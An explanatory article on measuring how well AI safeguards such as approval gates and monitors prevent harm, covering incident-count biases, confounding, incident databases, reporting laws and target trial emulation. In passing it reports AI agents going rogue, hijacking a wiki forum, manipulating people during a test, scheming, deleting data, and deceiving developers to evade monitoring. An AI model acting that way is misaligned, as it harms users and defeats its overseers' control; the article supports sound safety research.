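# Estimating the Effect of AI Safeguards from Incident Data

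## Why incident counts do not show whether a safeguard works

An AI safeguard is a measure added to a deployed AI system, or to the way people use it, to prevent or limit harm. Examples include a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a sandbox that isolates an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own by operating other software) from the outside world, and a rule that a person must approve certain actions. Safeguards cost money and slow work down, so developers and regulators have good reason to ask how much harm each one prevents.

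An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm, and a near miss is one in which it nearly did. Some definitions of an incident cover both. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes near harm, whereas the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" rests mainly on harm that has already occurred. Incident totals based on different definitions are not comparable.

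Even under a single definition, a count of incidents is a poor measure of how well a safeguard works. The count rises when people use the system more, when the operator looks harder for incidents, or when the operator becomes more willing to publish what it finds. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI published six cases of misbehaving agents, its first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October its disclosure page listed 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A plot of these cases by publication date would show a surge in the autumn, months after most of the misbehaviour took place.

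Epidemiologists and researchers who study road accidents, aviation and hospital infections have dealt with this kind of problem for decades. Most of the methods that suit AI incidents come from their work.

### The four parts of a count

The number of incidents on record is a product:

recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × probability of detection × probability of reporting

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could happen, such as miles, conversations or agent tasks. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The incident rate is the number of incidents that actually happen per unit of exposure. The probability of detection is the chance that an organisation notices an incident that has happened, and the probability of reporting is the chance that it discloses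 an incident it has noticed. The product of these two probabilities is the recording probability, the chance that an incident enters the data.

The equation gives the expected count, and the actual count varies around it by chance. The equation also uses averages, which can hide large differences between incidents. For example, an operator is far more likely to notice a deleted production database than a slow leak of customer records.

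Infectious-disease surveillance has the same structure. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) describes a pyramid in which some cases go uncounted at every level. In its illustration, 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those people see a doctor, and health authorities learn of 55% of the people who do. Dividing 1,000 reported cases by each of these probabilities gives an estimate of more than 3,300 infections. The calculation is easy, but the percentages are hard to find, and finding them for AI incidents requires special methods.

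Recent papers apply this reasoning to AI. Mengesha and colleagues, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a raw count combines the frequency of harm per unit of exposure, the scale of deployment, and how likely people are to observe and report harm. The equation above separates detection from reporting because they have different causes and an organisation can be good at one and bad at the other. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) notes that if reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, but better reporting, better detection or a doubling of deployment could also produce the same figure. A count of zero is no easier to interpret. Abraham and colleagues treat it as "absence of evidence", and the equation shows why, since a recording probability close to zero makes the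 expected count close to zero at any incident rate.

A safeguard that prevents incidents does so by lowering the incident rate, but the incident count also depends on other factors, whose effects can be very large. The simplest is exposure, the number of runs in which an incident could occur. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took problematic steps. But the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small percentage of bad runs can produce that total.

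Detection capacity, meaning how likely an organisation is to notice an incident, varies just as much. In October, Forlini described four cases from June. OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. Automatic monitoring also has wide gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, raised the alarm in 38.3% of incidents. A review of surgical infections, *Beyond the operating room*, cites a positive correlation between a hospital's recorded infection rate and the quality of its audits, so a low recorded rate may simply reflect weak auditing.

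Safeguards and detection also tend to improve together. After its agent incidents, OpenAI strengthened its security controls, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement-learning and evaluation traffic. The restrictions should reduce the number of incidents, and the monitoring should increase the share OpenAI notices, so a change in the incident count would reflect both effects.

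Reporting culture is an organisation's readiness to disclose what it has noticed. MacDonald (2026) recounts in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that an OpenAI incident in which agents hijacked a German wiki forum became public through Reuters rather than the company. A new disclosure framework, like the one OpenAI adopted that month, can raise the incident count even if agents behave exactly as before.

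Security maturity, the overall quality of an organisation's security practice apart from the safeguard under study, affects the true incident rate. A well-run organisation gives its agents fewer permissions and keeps better backups, so its rate is lower with or without the safeguard. Recording every incident would not correct for this difference.

### Causes, comparisons and selection

To say that a safeguard prevented incidents is to say that more would have happened without it. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened under different circumstances. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "bringing an umbrella prevented me from getting wet", which means that without the umbrella the speaker would have got wet, or would at least have been more likely to. Nobody can observe the same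 walk both with and without the umbrella. Researchers therefore compare groups, using the group without the safeguard to estimate what would have happened to the other group without it. This is valid only if the two groups would have had similar outcomes had neither used the safeguard.

The usual way to compare incident rates with and without a safeguard is the rate ratio, which is the rate with the safeguard divided by the rate without it. A ratio of 1 means the rates are the same, and 0.5 means the protected group had half as many incidents per unit of use. The ratio measures the safeguard's effect only if the unprotected group has the same incident rate that the protected group would have had without the safeguard.

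The most common problem with inferring a safeguard's effect from incident counts is a confounder, a factor that influences both whether an organisation adopts the safeguard and how many incidents occur or are recorded. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary study in which people with healthy gums own more bookshelves than people with gum disease, because richer and better-educated people own more books and also see the dentist more often. The finding holds up year after year in large, representative samples, even though bookshelves have no effect on gums. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of the bookshelves' effect more precise but would not correct it. Security maturity is a similar confounder for AI safeguards, since careful organisations adopt safeguards sooner and would tend to have fewer incidents even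 without them.

A causal diagram uses arrows to show which factors are assumed to influence which. A diagram for a safeguard would have one arrow from security maturity to adoption of the safeguard, another from maturity to incidents, and a third from adoption to incidents, which represents the effect being estimated. Detection capacity and reporting culture would have arrows to the incident record. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, often a stronger one than including it, and the data alone cannot prove that the diagram is right.

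A collider is a factor that two others influence. It biases an estimate only when an analyst holds it fixed or selects on it, which creates a false association between the other two. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* describes the case where a risk factor and an outcome both affect a person's chance of being in the sample. Inclusion in an incident database is also a collider. Suppose that open organisations report every incident, while secretive ones report only those too serious to hide. The secretive organisations' incidents in the database will then be more serious on average, even if both kinds of organisation have the same incidents.

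*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and sorts them by how independently the system acted. Among records of generative systems in which the agent itself took the action, somebody had suffered real harm in 54% of those for fully autonomous systems, but in only 8% of those for systems that needed a person's approval. This difference is weak evidence that human approval prevents harm, because 23 of the 25 approval-gated records were research demonstrations or vulnerability disclosures, which seldom involve actual harm whatever the system. Only two came from failures or attacks in the field. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the whole catalogue so that each group had the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares were 45% and 41%. Those figures are also unreliable, because in some categories they depend on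 only one or two approval-gated records.

Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, do not treat the pattern as an effect of autonomy. The catalogue has no exposure figures or matched systems, and they write that "controls that hold are seldom reported". For example, when a reviewer refuses an agent's request to wipe a disk, there is usually nothing to disclose.

### The approval gate, worked through

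In an invented example, the safeguard's true effect is known, so each distortion can be traced separately. Some companies that use AI agents adopt an approval gate, which requires a person to approve any irreversible action, such as deleting data or sending a payment. Other companies do not. The adopters are more careful, so they would have had fewer incidents per task even without the gate. They also notice and disclose a much larger share of their incidents, and they happen to use agents more.

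| | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 4 million | 2 million |
| True incidents per million tasks | 20 | 50 |
| Incidents per million tasks without the gate | 40 | 50 |
| True incidents | 80 | 100 |
| Recording probability | 40% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 32 | 10 |

The gate cuts the adopters' incident rate from 40 to 20 per million tasks, so the true rate ratio is 0.5. In practice, an analyst would see the bottom row and might also see the top one.

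Adopters recorded 32 incidents and non-adopters recorded 10, a ratio of 3.2, so on raw counts the human approval gate appears to make agents much more dangerous. Dividing by the number of tasks gives 8 recorded incidents per million tasks for adopters and 5 for non-adopters. The ratio falls to 1.6, but the gate still appears harmful.

The next step is to correct for the probability that an incident is recorded. The adopters' eight recorded incidents per million tasks, at a recording probability of 40%, imply 20 true ones, and the non-adopters' five, at 10%, imply 50. The ratio is now 0.4, so the gate appears to prevent 60% of incidents. This overstates the effect, because the adopters have better security and would have had only 40 incidents per million without the gate. The correct ratio is 20 divided by 40, or 0.5. Over 4 million tasks the gate prevented 80 incidents, whereas a comparison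 with the non-adopters' rate would give 120.

The raw ratio splits into its parts exactly:

3.2 = 2 (exposure) × 4 (recording) × 0.8 (maturity) × 0.5 (the gate)

Exposure and recording push the ratio up and make the gate look worse than it is, while security maturity pushes the ratio down. Because these biases partly offset each other, removing one may not bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose an analyst has divided by tasks and has no information about recording. Correctly adjusting for security maturity then moves the ratio from 1.6 to 2.0, further from the true value of 0.5.

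Biases can also cancel. If the adopters' recording probability were 12.5% instead of 40%, each group would have 10 recorded incidents, and the plain per-task ratio would be exactly 0.5, the correct value. Correcting only for recording would change it to 0.4, and adjusting only for maturity would change it to about 0.63. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026), a paper on measuring the strength of confounding, gives a mathematical example with two confounders and a treatment that has no effect. The unadjusted comparison correctly gives zero, but adjusting for either confounder alone produces a spurious effect. Whether an estimate changes after an adjustment is therefore weak evidence about whether it is right. The analyst has to consider all the major biases and their likely directions before trusting a correction for any one of them.

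### Why there is often no experiment

A randomised experiment would remove much of this difficulty. If a coin toss decides which teams get the gate, both groups will have roughly the same mix of careful and careless teams, and will also be similar in ways nobody has thought to measure. Bashir and colleagues stress that this balance holds only on average, and that the groups in a small trial can still differ by chance.

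Such trials are often missing for AI safeguards, partly because serious harms are rare. At the rates in the example, a trial with 100,000 tasks in each group would average four incidents without the gate and two with it, a difference that chance could easily produce or erase. Vendors also tend to switch a safeguard on for every customer at once, which leaves no comparison group. Where people already believe that a safeguard prevents serious harm, withholding it for research is hard to defend. And a company that has tested a safeguard internally may keep the result secret, especially if publishing it would show attackers which defences are weak.

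These obstacles do not always apply. A company that is introducing an approval gate, but cannot do so everywhere on the same day, can randomly choose the order in which its teams receive it. Every team eventually gets the gate, and the teams still waiting are a fair comparison group in the meantime. Organisations that can do this should, because the result will depend on far fewer assumptions than any analysis of existing records.

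Even in a randomised trial, the gate can change the share of incidents that are recorded, because a reviewer who inspects every irreversible action will probably notice incidents that would otherwise have gone unseen. If the gate halves the true incident rate but doubles the share of incidents recorded, both groups will have the same recorded rate (a rate ratio of 1), and the gate will seem useless. Evaluators can avoid this by searching for incidents in the same way in both groups, for instance by having auditors who do not know which teams have the gate check a random sample of tasks from each group.

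## Choosing an incident source and knowing what it leaves out

Most analysts cannot send auditors into a company to look for incidents, so they rely on public databases, regulators' files or developers' own disclosures, and the choice of source can decide the answer. In July 2026 the Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that collects cases of AI systems escaping their users' control, logged more than 300 cases, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). In the OECD's news-based monitor, that whole month appears as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The AI Incident Database (AIID) gained 148 entries between May and July, of which Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, put 11 in his group for agents, cybersecurity and operational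 misuse. An analyst evaluating an agent safeguard introduced that June would get a different incident history from each source.

### The stages between an event and an entry

Suppose an AI agent at a retailer deletes a table of customer orders. Before the event can appear in a public database, it has to pass six stages:

- Detection: somebody notices that the orders are gone.
- Attribution: somebody traces the loss to the agent, and not to an engineer or a faulty script.
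- Internal recording: an employee writes it down somewhere that colleagues can find it later.
- Disclosure: the company, a customer or a journalist tells outsiders.
- Capture: the people or software behind the database find that disclosure.
- Scope: the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

In the equation for recorded incidents, the probability of detection covers detection and attribution, and the probability of reporting covers internal recording and disclosure. Capture and scope depend on the source, so the same incident can have a fair chance of entering one database and no chance of entering another. Losses compound across the six stages, so if 80% of the incidents that reached each stage passed it, only 26% (0.8⁶) would end up in the database.

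A source that captures only a small percentage of incidents does not bias a comparison if the percentage is the same with and without the safeguard. But a safeguard can change an incident's chance of being captured at several stages. An approval gate makes incidents more likely to be detected, because a reviewer is watching. It may make them less likely to be attributed to the AI, because if a person clicked "approve" before an AI agent deleted data, the company may blame the deletion on human error. The gate also leaves a log of approvals, which makes incidents easier to record internally.

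An approval gate can even affect whether an event is included in the database. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), Atherton and McGregor tell editors to count a near miss only if something independent of the AI system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, the event qualifies. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually does not qualify, because a built-in safeguard contained it. It is unclear whether an event stopped at an approval gate qualifies. The guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and workflows, so one editor might treat a reviewer who refuses a deletion as part of the system and leave the event out. The guide does count a case in which a bank employee stops a customer from paying a voice-cloning scammer, and another editor might compare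 the reviewer to that employee and include the event. An analyst who used AIID near misses to estimate how often agents attempt something dangerous could therefore undercount attempts by agents behind a gate.

### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database (AIID) draws mainly on press reports, which anyone can submit and editors review. An entry needs an alleged harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI system. Editors normally exclude benchmark failures and security demonstrations that hurt nobody. The database's numbering had reached 1,697 by 19 September 2026.

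Companies supply little of the incident data. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that only 5.8% of the incidents added since editors began tagging responses in 2023 had a response from the developer or deployer. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, studied 1,901 incidents involving companies that file with the US securities regulator and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them.

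The editors' interests and working hours also affect the totals. Atherton noticed AI-generated election videos in Kosovo and searched back through the local press, which produced a cluster of Kosovo entries. He warns against reading that cluster as a measure of frequency. In September 2026 the editors added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant that a local station had covered in October 2022. The database grew by about 11 entries a week both from May to July and from then until 19 September. This is consistent with editors' time limiting how fast the database grows, although two periods are too few to show it.

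An analyst should sort AIID entries by incident date rather than entry date. The latest months will still be incomplete because incidents are often reported late. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days between an incident and its report. If a company introduced a safeguard three months ago, some of the apparent fall in incidents since then will be due to this delay.

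The standard AIID fields name the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. No field records which safeguards were in place, so that information appears only if an editor mentions it in the description. The deployer field can also include attackers. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that when hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the editors listed the hackers as deployers alongside Meta. An analyst who wants to know whose safeguards failed has to recode such entries.

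The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger, because language models select and classify events instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it starts from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. A small model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The monitor gathers articles for only four days after an event, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. For example, a lawsuit over an old accident may become a new entry in the monitor, whereas the AIID would add it to the existing one.

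By the end of October 2026 the OECD listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards. Allmendinger and colleagues screened its records up to early September for actual harm and merged duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents. The AIID and a similar hand-edited catalogue, AIAAIC, together supplied another 2,872. The OECD also takes a broad view of harm. Its monitor classed a 5% workforce cut at Barclays as an incident because the bank was using more AI (OECD entry, October 2026).

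The OECD also publishes incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has declined. The share corrects for the volume of news, which is a poor substitute for the amount of use. A stock-market boom that doubled AI news coverage would halve the share without making any system safer. The OECD also switched from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024 and is still reclassifying earlier entries, so a comparison that spans that month may reflect the change in method.

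### Users' posts and developers' disclosures

The Loss of Control Observatory collects incidents from the social network X rather than from press reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method. Scripts search X for posts about AI systems misbehaving that include a screenshot or a link to the conversation. The researchers then score each case out of nine for evidence of scheming (the covert pursuit of goals the user does not share) or related behaviour. They remove duplicates and count each case that scores at least five as an incident. From more than 183,000 transcripts, they identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports 158 incidents in June, 306 in July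 and a total of 1,664 for 2026 by late August.

Eastern Eye (2026) reports that most of this year's cases came from software developers using AI at work, and that each depended on a user noticing the behaviour, thinking it important and posting it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared incidents with public interest in scheming. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over their study period while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so incidents per post rose about 2.9-fold. More talk about scheming is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but growth in the use of agents could still explain much of it. The researchers also strip usernames for privacy, so an analyst studying safeguards can often see which model misbehaved but seldom which organisation was using it or what controls it had.

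Developers have far better records but publish little of them. If the investigations that Axios reported in September covered only 10,000 episodes, they would still cover more than 500 times as many as the 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, quotes Axios as calling the problem "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". The two counts are not directly comparable, because the Axios figure covers several organisations and many of the episodes may prove harmless. Still, with so many episodes to choose from, a developer can change its public count a great deal by slightly moving its threshold for publication.

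There is no common threshold for what counts as an incident. IST, a US think tank on security and technology, reviews three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) and treats disclosure standards as an open question. In one of them, a Claude agent tried to manipulate people during a cybersecurity test that the AI Security Institute had permitted. Some developers would call this an incident, while others would call it a test result.

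### Reports that the law requires

California has the most useful public incident record for any AI technology. Companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads must report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their autonomous miles each year. The state can penalise companies that do not. An analyst therefore knows what triggers a report, which company was involved and how many autonomous miles it drove, which measures exposure. The reports do not include a history of each company's safeguards, so the analyst has to find that elsewhere.

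In 2021, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered makers and operators of automated-driving and some driver-assistance systems to report crashes nationwide. These reports cover more places and more kinds of vehicle, but the order does not require companies to report mileage. NHTSA has since amended the order, so anyone using a long series should check whether a change in the count follows a change in the reporting threshold. Abraham and colleagues suggest these reports as a source on crash severity.

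Laws written for AI in general have much higher reporting thresholds. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a "serious incident", meaning a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for everything else. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so a regular flow of Article 73 reports is unlikely before then. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office.

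California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "critical safety incidents" at developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. These include deaths or injuries after somebody steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, and any harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect in 2027.

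The retailer's deleted orders would almost certainly fall below California's threshold, and would count in the EU only if the agent was a high-risk system and the damage was serious. Reports of qualifying incidents go to the authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the EU nor the two states require anyone to publish them.

| Source | Who reports | What triggers an entry | Denominator | Information on safeguards |
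|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Mostly journalists; editors select | Alleged harm or near harm | None | Sometimes in the description |
| OECD monitor | Journalists; language models select | Actual or plausible harm | Share of AI news | Only what the articles mention |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Users of X | Evidence of scheming in a transcript | Posts about scheming | Only what the transcript shows |
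| Developers' disclosures | The developer | The developer's judgement | Rarely public | Sometimes in the account |
| California DMV | Companies testing self-driving cars | A collision | Autonomous miles | Must come from elsewhere |
| Federal crash reports | Makers and operators | A crash above the threshold | None | Must come from elsewhere |
| EU serious-incident reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious harm | None public | Product and version, for authorities only |
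| SB 53 reports | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | None public | Not public |

### How well the AIID follows the crash reports

News-based databases are the easiest to obtain, so it matters whether their counts rise and fall with the real number of incidents. Researchers can check this for self-driving cars, because the DMV reports are a much more complete series. Abraham and colleagues compared the two from January 2019 to February 2025. (They give the overlap as 85 months, although those dates span only 74.) The AIID had at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while the DMV had up to 22 collisions.

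The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Slow press coverage does not explain the weak correlation. Shifting the AIID series by up to six months in either direction raised it to at most 0.199, at a two-month lag, and it was not statistically significant at any shift.

They then sorted the months of each series into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the number of incidents and its recent trend. The two series put 15.3% of months in the same phase, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses such agreement as a share of the possible improvement on chance:

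kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The DMV and AIID series matched in 13 of 85 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. An algorithm that looks for abrupt shifts in level found five in the DMV series and three in the AIID series, and only two of them coincided.

Press selection is only one reason for the mismatch. The AIID series includes incidents outside California and some involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, neither of which belongs in the DMV's testing record. It also has no incidents in 54% of the months, and with so few events, even a random sample of the DMV collisions would follow the full series only loosely. These points weaken the result as evidence about journalism, but the same scarcity and mixed scope would also affect an analysis that used AIID counts to evaluate a safeguard.

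The robotaxi company Cruise is an example of how this can affect an evaluation. In October 2023 it suspended operations after one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Its collisions in the DMV reports had been running at six to eight a month and fell to near zero, and the algorithm found a break at the time of the suspension. The AIID series averaged 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. That difference is well within chance, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a burst of media coverage. Other companies may also have contributed, since the AIID series covers the whole industry and the DMV figures here are for Cruise alone.

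Taking every car off the road is about the most effective way to prevent collisions, but it works by eliminating driving, so it provides no evidence about safety per mile. If the AIID count did not fall after the cars were removed, the count is very unlikely to show the effect of a better braking system.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can still learn a good deal by reading the entries. From the AIID reports, they picked out Waymo's early testing, Cruise's arrival in California, and Cruise's exit. Two of these matched important shifts in the DMV series. The researchers already knew the industry's history, which weakens this evidence, but it does suggest that the written accounts can be useful where the totals are not. The totals are probably even worse for agents working inside companies, because failures such as a deleted table don't happen in public as car crashes do.

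### Which source for which question

For a safeguard in self-driving cars, the DMV reports are the natural starting point if the cars were in the testing programme throughout and the company's dates for the safeguard are reliable. Federal reports can extend the analysis to other states if the analyst can find mileage for those states.

The AIID and developers' own accounts are better suited to studying how a safeguard fails. One well-documented case of a reviewer approving a disastrous deletion can show that the approval screen hid the relevant file names, but neither source can show how often that happens. The Observatory can help establish whether a kind of misbehaviour known from laboratory tests also occurs in ordinary use, and so whether a safeguard against it has anything to prevent. The OECD monitor is a reasonable guide to which harms attract press attention in different countries.

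Reports filed under the EU and state laws may eventually be the best evidence on rare and severe harms, but only for the authorities that receive them and researchers those authorities give access to.

An analyst can't measure the effect of the approval gate from any of the public sources. That requires companies' internal logs, showing the number of agent tasks, the incidents and the dates when each team had the gate. The logs should cover companies with and without the gate, because using different sources for the two groups can be worse than using one poor source for both. In the invented example, the adopters' own records contain 32 incidents. Suppose the non-adopters refuse to share theirs and the analyst uses press reports instead, which cover 1% of their 100 incidents. The analyst then compares 32 incidents with one, and after dividing by tasks, the gate appears to make agents 16 times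 as dangerous.

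## Defining the comparison and drawing the causal assumptions

Even if several companies shared their internal logs, including the date on which each team switched on the approval gate, an analyst would still have to choose which teams to compare, from what date and for how long. A bad choice can reverse the result, as it did with hormone therapy. Early observational studies found less heart disease among women who took hormones after the menopause, but a later randomised trial found more. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, attribute the discrepancy to the choice of comparison. The early studies compared women who were already taking hormones with women who were not, and many of those whom the treatment had harmed were no longer among the users. Other researchers reanalysed the same data, comparing women who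 were just starting treatment with women who did not start, and found a higher risk, as the trial had.

The reanalysis followed the logic of target trial emulation, which Hernán and Robins (2016) set out in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*. The analyst first writes the protocol of the randomised experiment that would answer the question (the target trial), then imitates each part of it with existing records.

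### The experiment one would have run

Some methods for AI incidents already require a precise question. Mengesha and colleagues use the template "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", which fixes who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. For example, among agent deployments that can take irreversible actions, how many harmful ones occur per year? The answer is a rate for one group, with nothing to compare it with. When use grows and harm per unit of exposure falls, Mengesha and colleagues call the trend "Mitigating" and take it as a sign that safeguards are working. But better models or more careful users could produce the same fall. A target trial adds a second strategy and a common starting date. For the approval gate, it could look like this:

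| Part of the protocol | In the experiment | With existing records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Agent deployments that can delete data or send payments, have three months of logs and have never had a gate | The same rules, using only information from before the start |
| Strategies | Switch on a gate for all deletions and payments within a month and keep it for a year, or run without one for a year | The same |
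| Assignment | A coin toss | The company's own choice, with adjustment for the reasons behind it |
| Follow-up | From the coin toss until a year later, or until the deployment closes | From the first day of a month in which the deployment is eligible |
| Outcome | A deletion or payment by the agent that causes a loss above a fixed sum, found by auditors who do not know which teams have the gate | The same event, found in the company's logs |
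| Contrast | The rate ratio for being told to use the gate, and for actually using it | The rate ratio for actually using it |
| Analysis | Compare the groups | Compare the groups after adjustment |

The outcome also needs a counting rule. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count a recurring failure, as one incident or many, as an open problem. An agent that deletes 300 tables in a loop could add 1 or 300 to the count, so the analyst should choose the rule before looking at the results.

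A deployment without a gate in March may still have none in April, so it has many possible starting dates. Hernán and Robins suggest running a separate small trial for each month. The March trial compares eligible deployments that adopt the gate in March with those that do not, and the April trial does the same for April. One deployment can appear in several trials, and the analyst must account for this when calculating uncertainty.

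Because companies have a month to switch on the gate, an incident can happen before it is clear which strategy a deployment is following. Suppose an agent wipes a customer table on 10 March and the company switches on the gate on 20 March. On 10 March, the deployment's history was consistent with both strategies, so counting the incident only against "no gate" would make the gate look more effective than it is. One solution is to enter two copies of the deployment, one under each strategy, so that the incident counts against both. Each copy leaves the analysis when the real deployment departs from its strategy. Here the "no gate" copy leaves on 20 March. If the company had not switched on the gate by the end of the month, the "gate" copy would have left then. These departures are not random, because a scare may make a company switch on the gate sooner. The analyst therefore gives more weight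 to the remaining copies that most resemble the ones that left.

Because copied deployments start out identical in both groups, an analyst can use the records to estimate only the effect of actually following each strategy. An experiment could measure the effect of telling teams to use the gate, whether or not they kept it on, and a regulator considering a mandate would want that figure. If half the teams switched the gate off after two weeks, the effect of the instruction would be small even if the gate worked well.

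Assignment is the hardest part of a trial to emulate, because no analysis can make a company's choice random. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, prefers the word "approximation" for this reason. Vart cites a comparison between medical trials and emulations of them, in which 34% of the estimates did not agree, even though the researchers had picked trials that seemed feasible to emulate. In the half of the trials that they could not emulate closely, the correlation between the trial and emulation results was 0.53. Vart likens the chance of a valid conclusion in such cases to a coin flip. This seems too harsh, because a correlation of 0.53 means the emulations were somewhat informative, but an analyst with incomplete company logs should not expect to do better.

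### The causal diagram

To imitate the coin toss, the analyst adjusts for the reasons why some companies adopt the gate and others do not. A causal diagram helps to identify them. For the approval gate, it would have these arrows:

- Security maturity influences adoption of the gate, true incidents, detection capacity and reporting culture.
- The riskiness of the agent's work influences adoption and true incidents.
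- The gate influences true incidents, which is the effect to estimate, and also detection capacity.
- True incidents, detection capacity and reporting culture all influence recorded incidents.

It is easy to overlook how risky the work is, and doing so can make a good safeguard look harmful. Security Decision Science's *Measuring Control Effectiveness* points out that the most-attacked edge of a network will still have more incidents with a firewall than a quiet segment has without one. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of research on cyber risk, shows how simple comparisons can link higher security spending, or even installing updates, to more break-ins. Studies that account for threat and exposure find that security does matter.

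Studies based on public reports need another arrow in the causal diagram, from public attention to reported incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes an "attention bias" in the AI Incident Database, where more public interest in AI leads to more reports. Companies may also adopt a gate after a well-publicised disaster, which would make public attention a confounder. The monthly trials remove much of this problem because both groups in each trial are exposed to the same news.

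The analyst should adjust for maturity, riskiness, detection capacity and reporting culture as they stood before follow-up began. Maturity is hard to measure and needs methods of its own. Detection capacity and reporting culture may not cause incidents, but adopters tend to be stronger in both, and both affect the recorded count. The analyst should also adjust for the company's earlier incidents, since a bad month may have prompted it to adopt the gate.

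Anything that happens after the start needs more care, because the gate may have caused it. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) write expected loss as a product of three terms: the probability that a system fails, the probability that a failure leads to harm, and the average severity of the harm. An approval gate mainly reduces the probability that a failure leads to harm. An analyst who compared only deployments in which the same share of failures got through would remove the effect under study.

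Srivastava and Sah assume that human oversight does not change how often the system fails, but accept that this may be wrong. For example, teams that trust their reviewers may give agents riskier work. Suppose a review gate halves incidents on any given kind of task, but the riskier work raises the underlying rate by 30%. The gate's overall effect is then a rate ratio of 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 for the company. Adjusting for the new mix of tasks would give 0.5, the effect on a fixed kind of task. Both can be useful, but the analyst has to say which one the study estimates.

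Comparing only deployments with equal detection capacity after the start can also create a false association between the gate and incidents. Companies often improve their monitoring after an incident, so both incidents and the gate affect later detection capacity, which makes it a collider.

### Safeguards that also reveal incidents

The problem is worst for a monitor, software that watches an agent's actions, blocks some of them and alerts staff to others. Suppose that without a monitor a company has 50 incidents per million tasks, detects 20% of them and reports half of those it detects. It records five. With the monitor it has 40 incidents, detects 60% and still reports half, so it records 12. The ratio of recorded rates is 2.4, which combines two effects:

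2.4 = 0.8 (occurrence) × 3 (recording)

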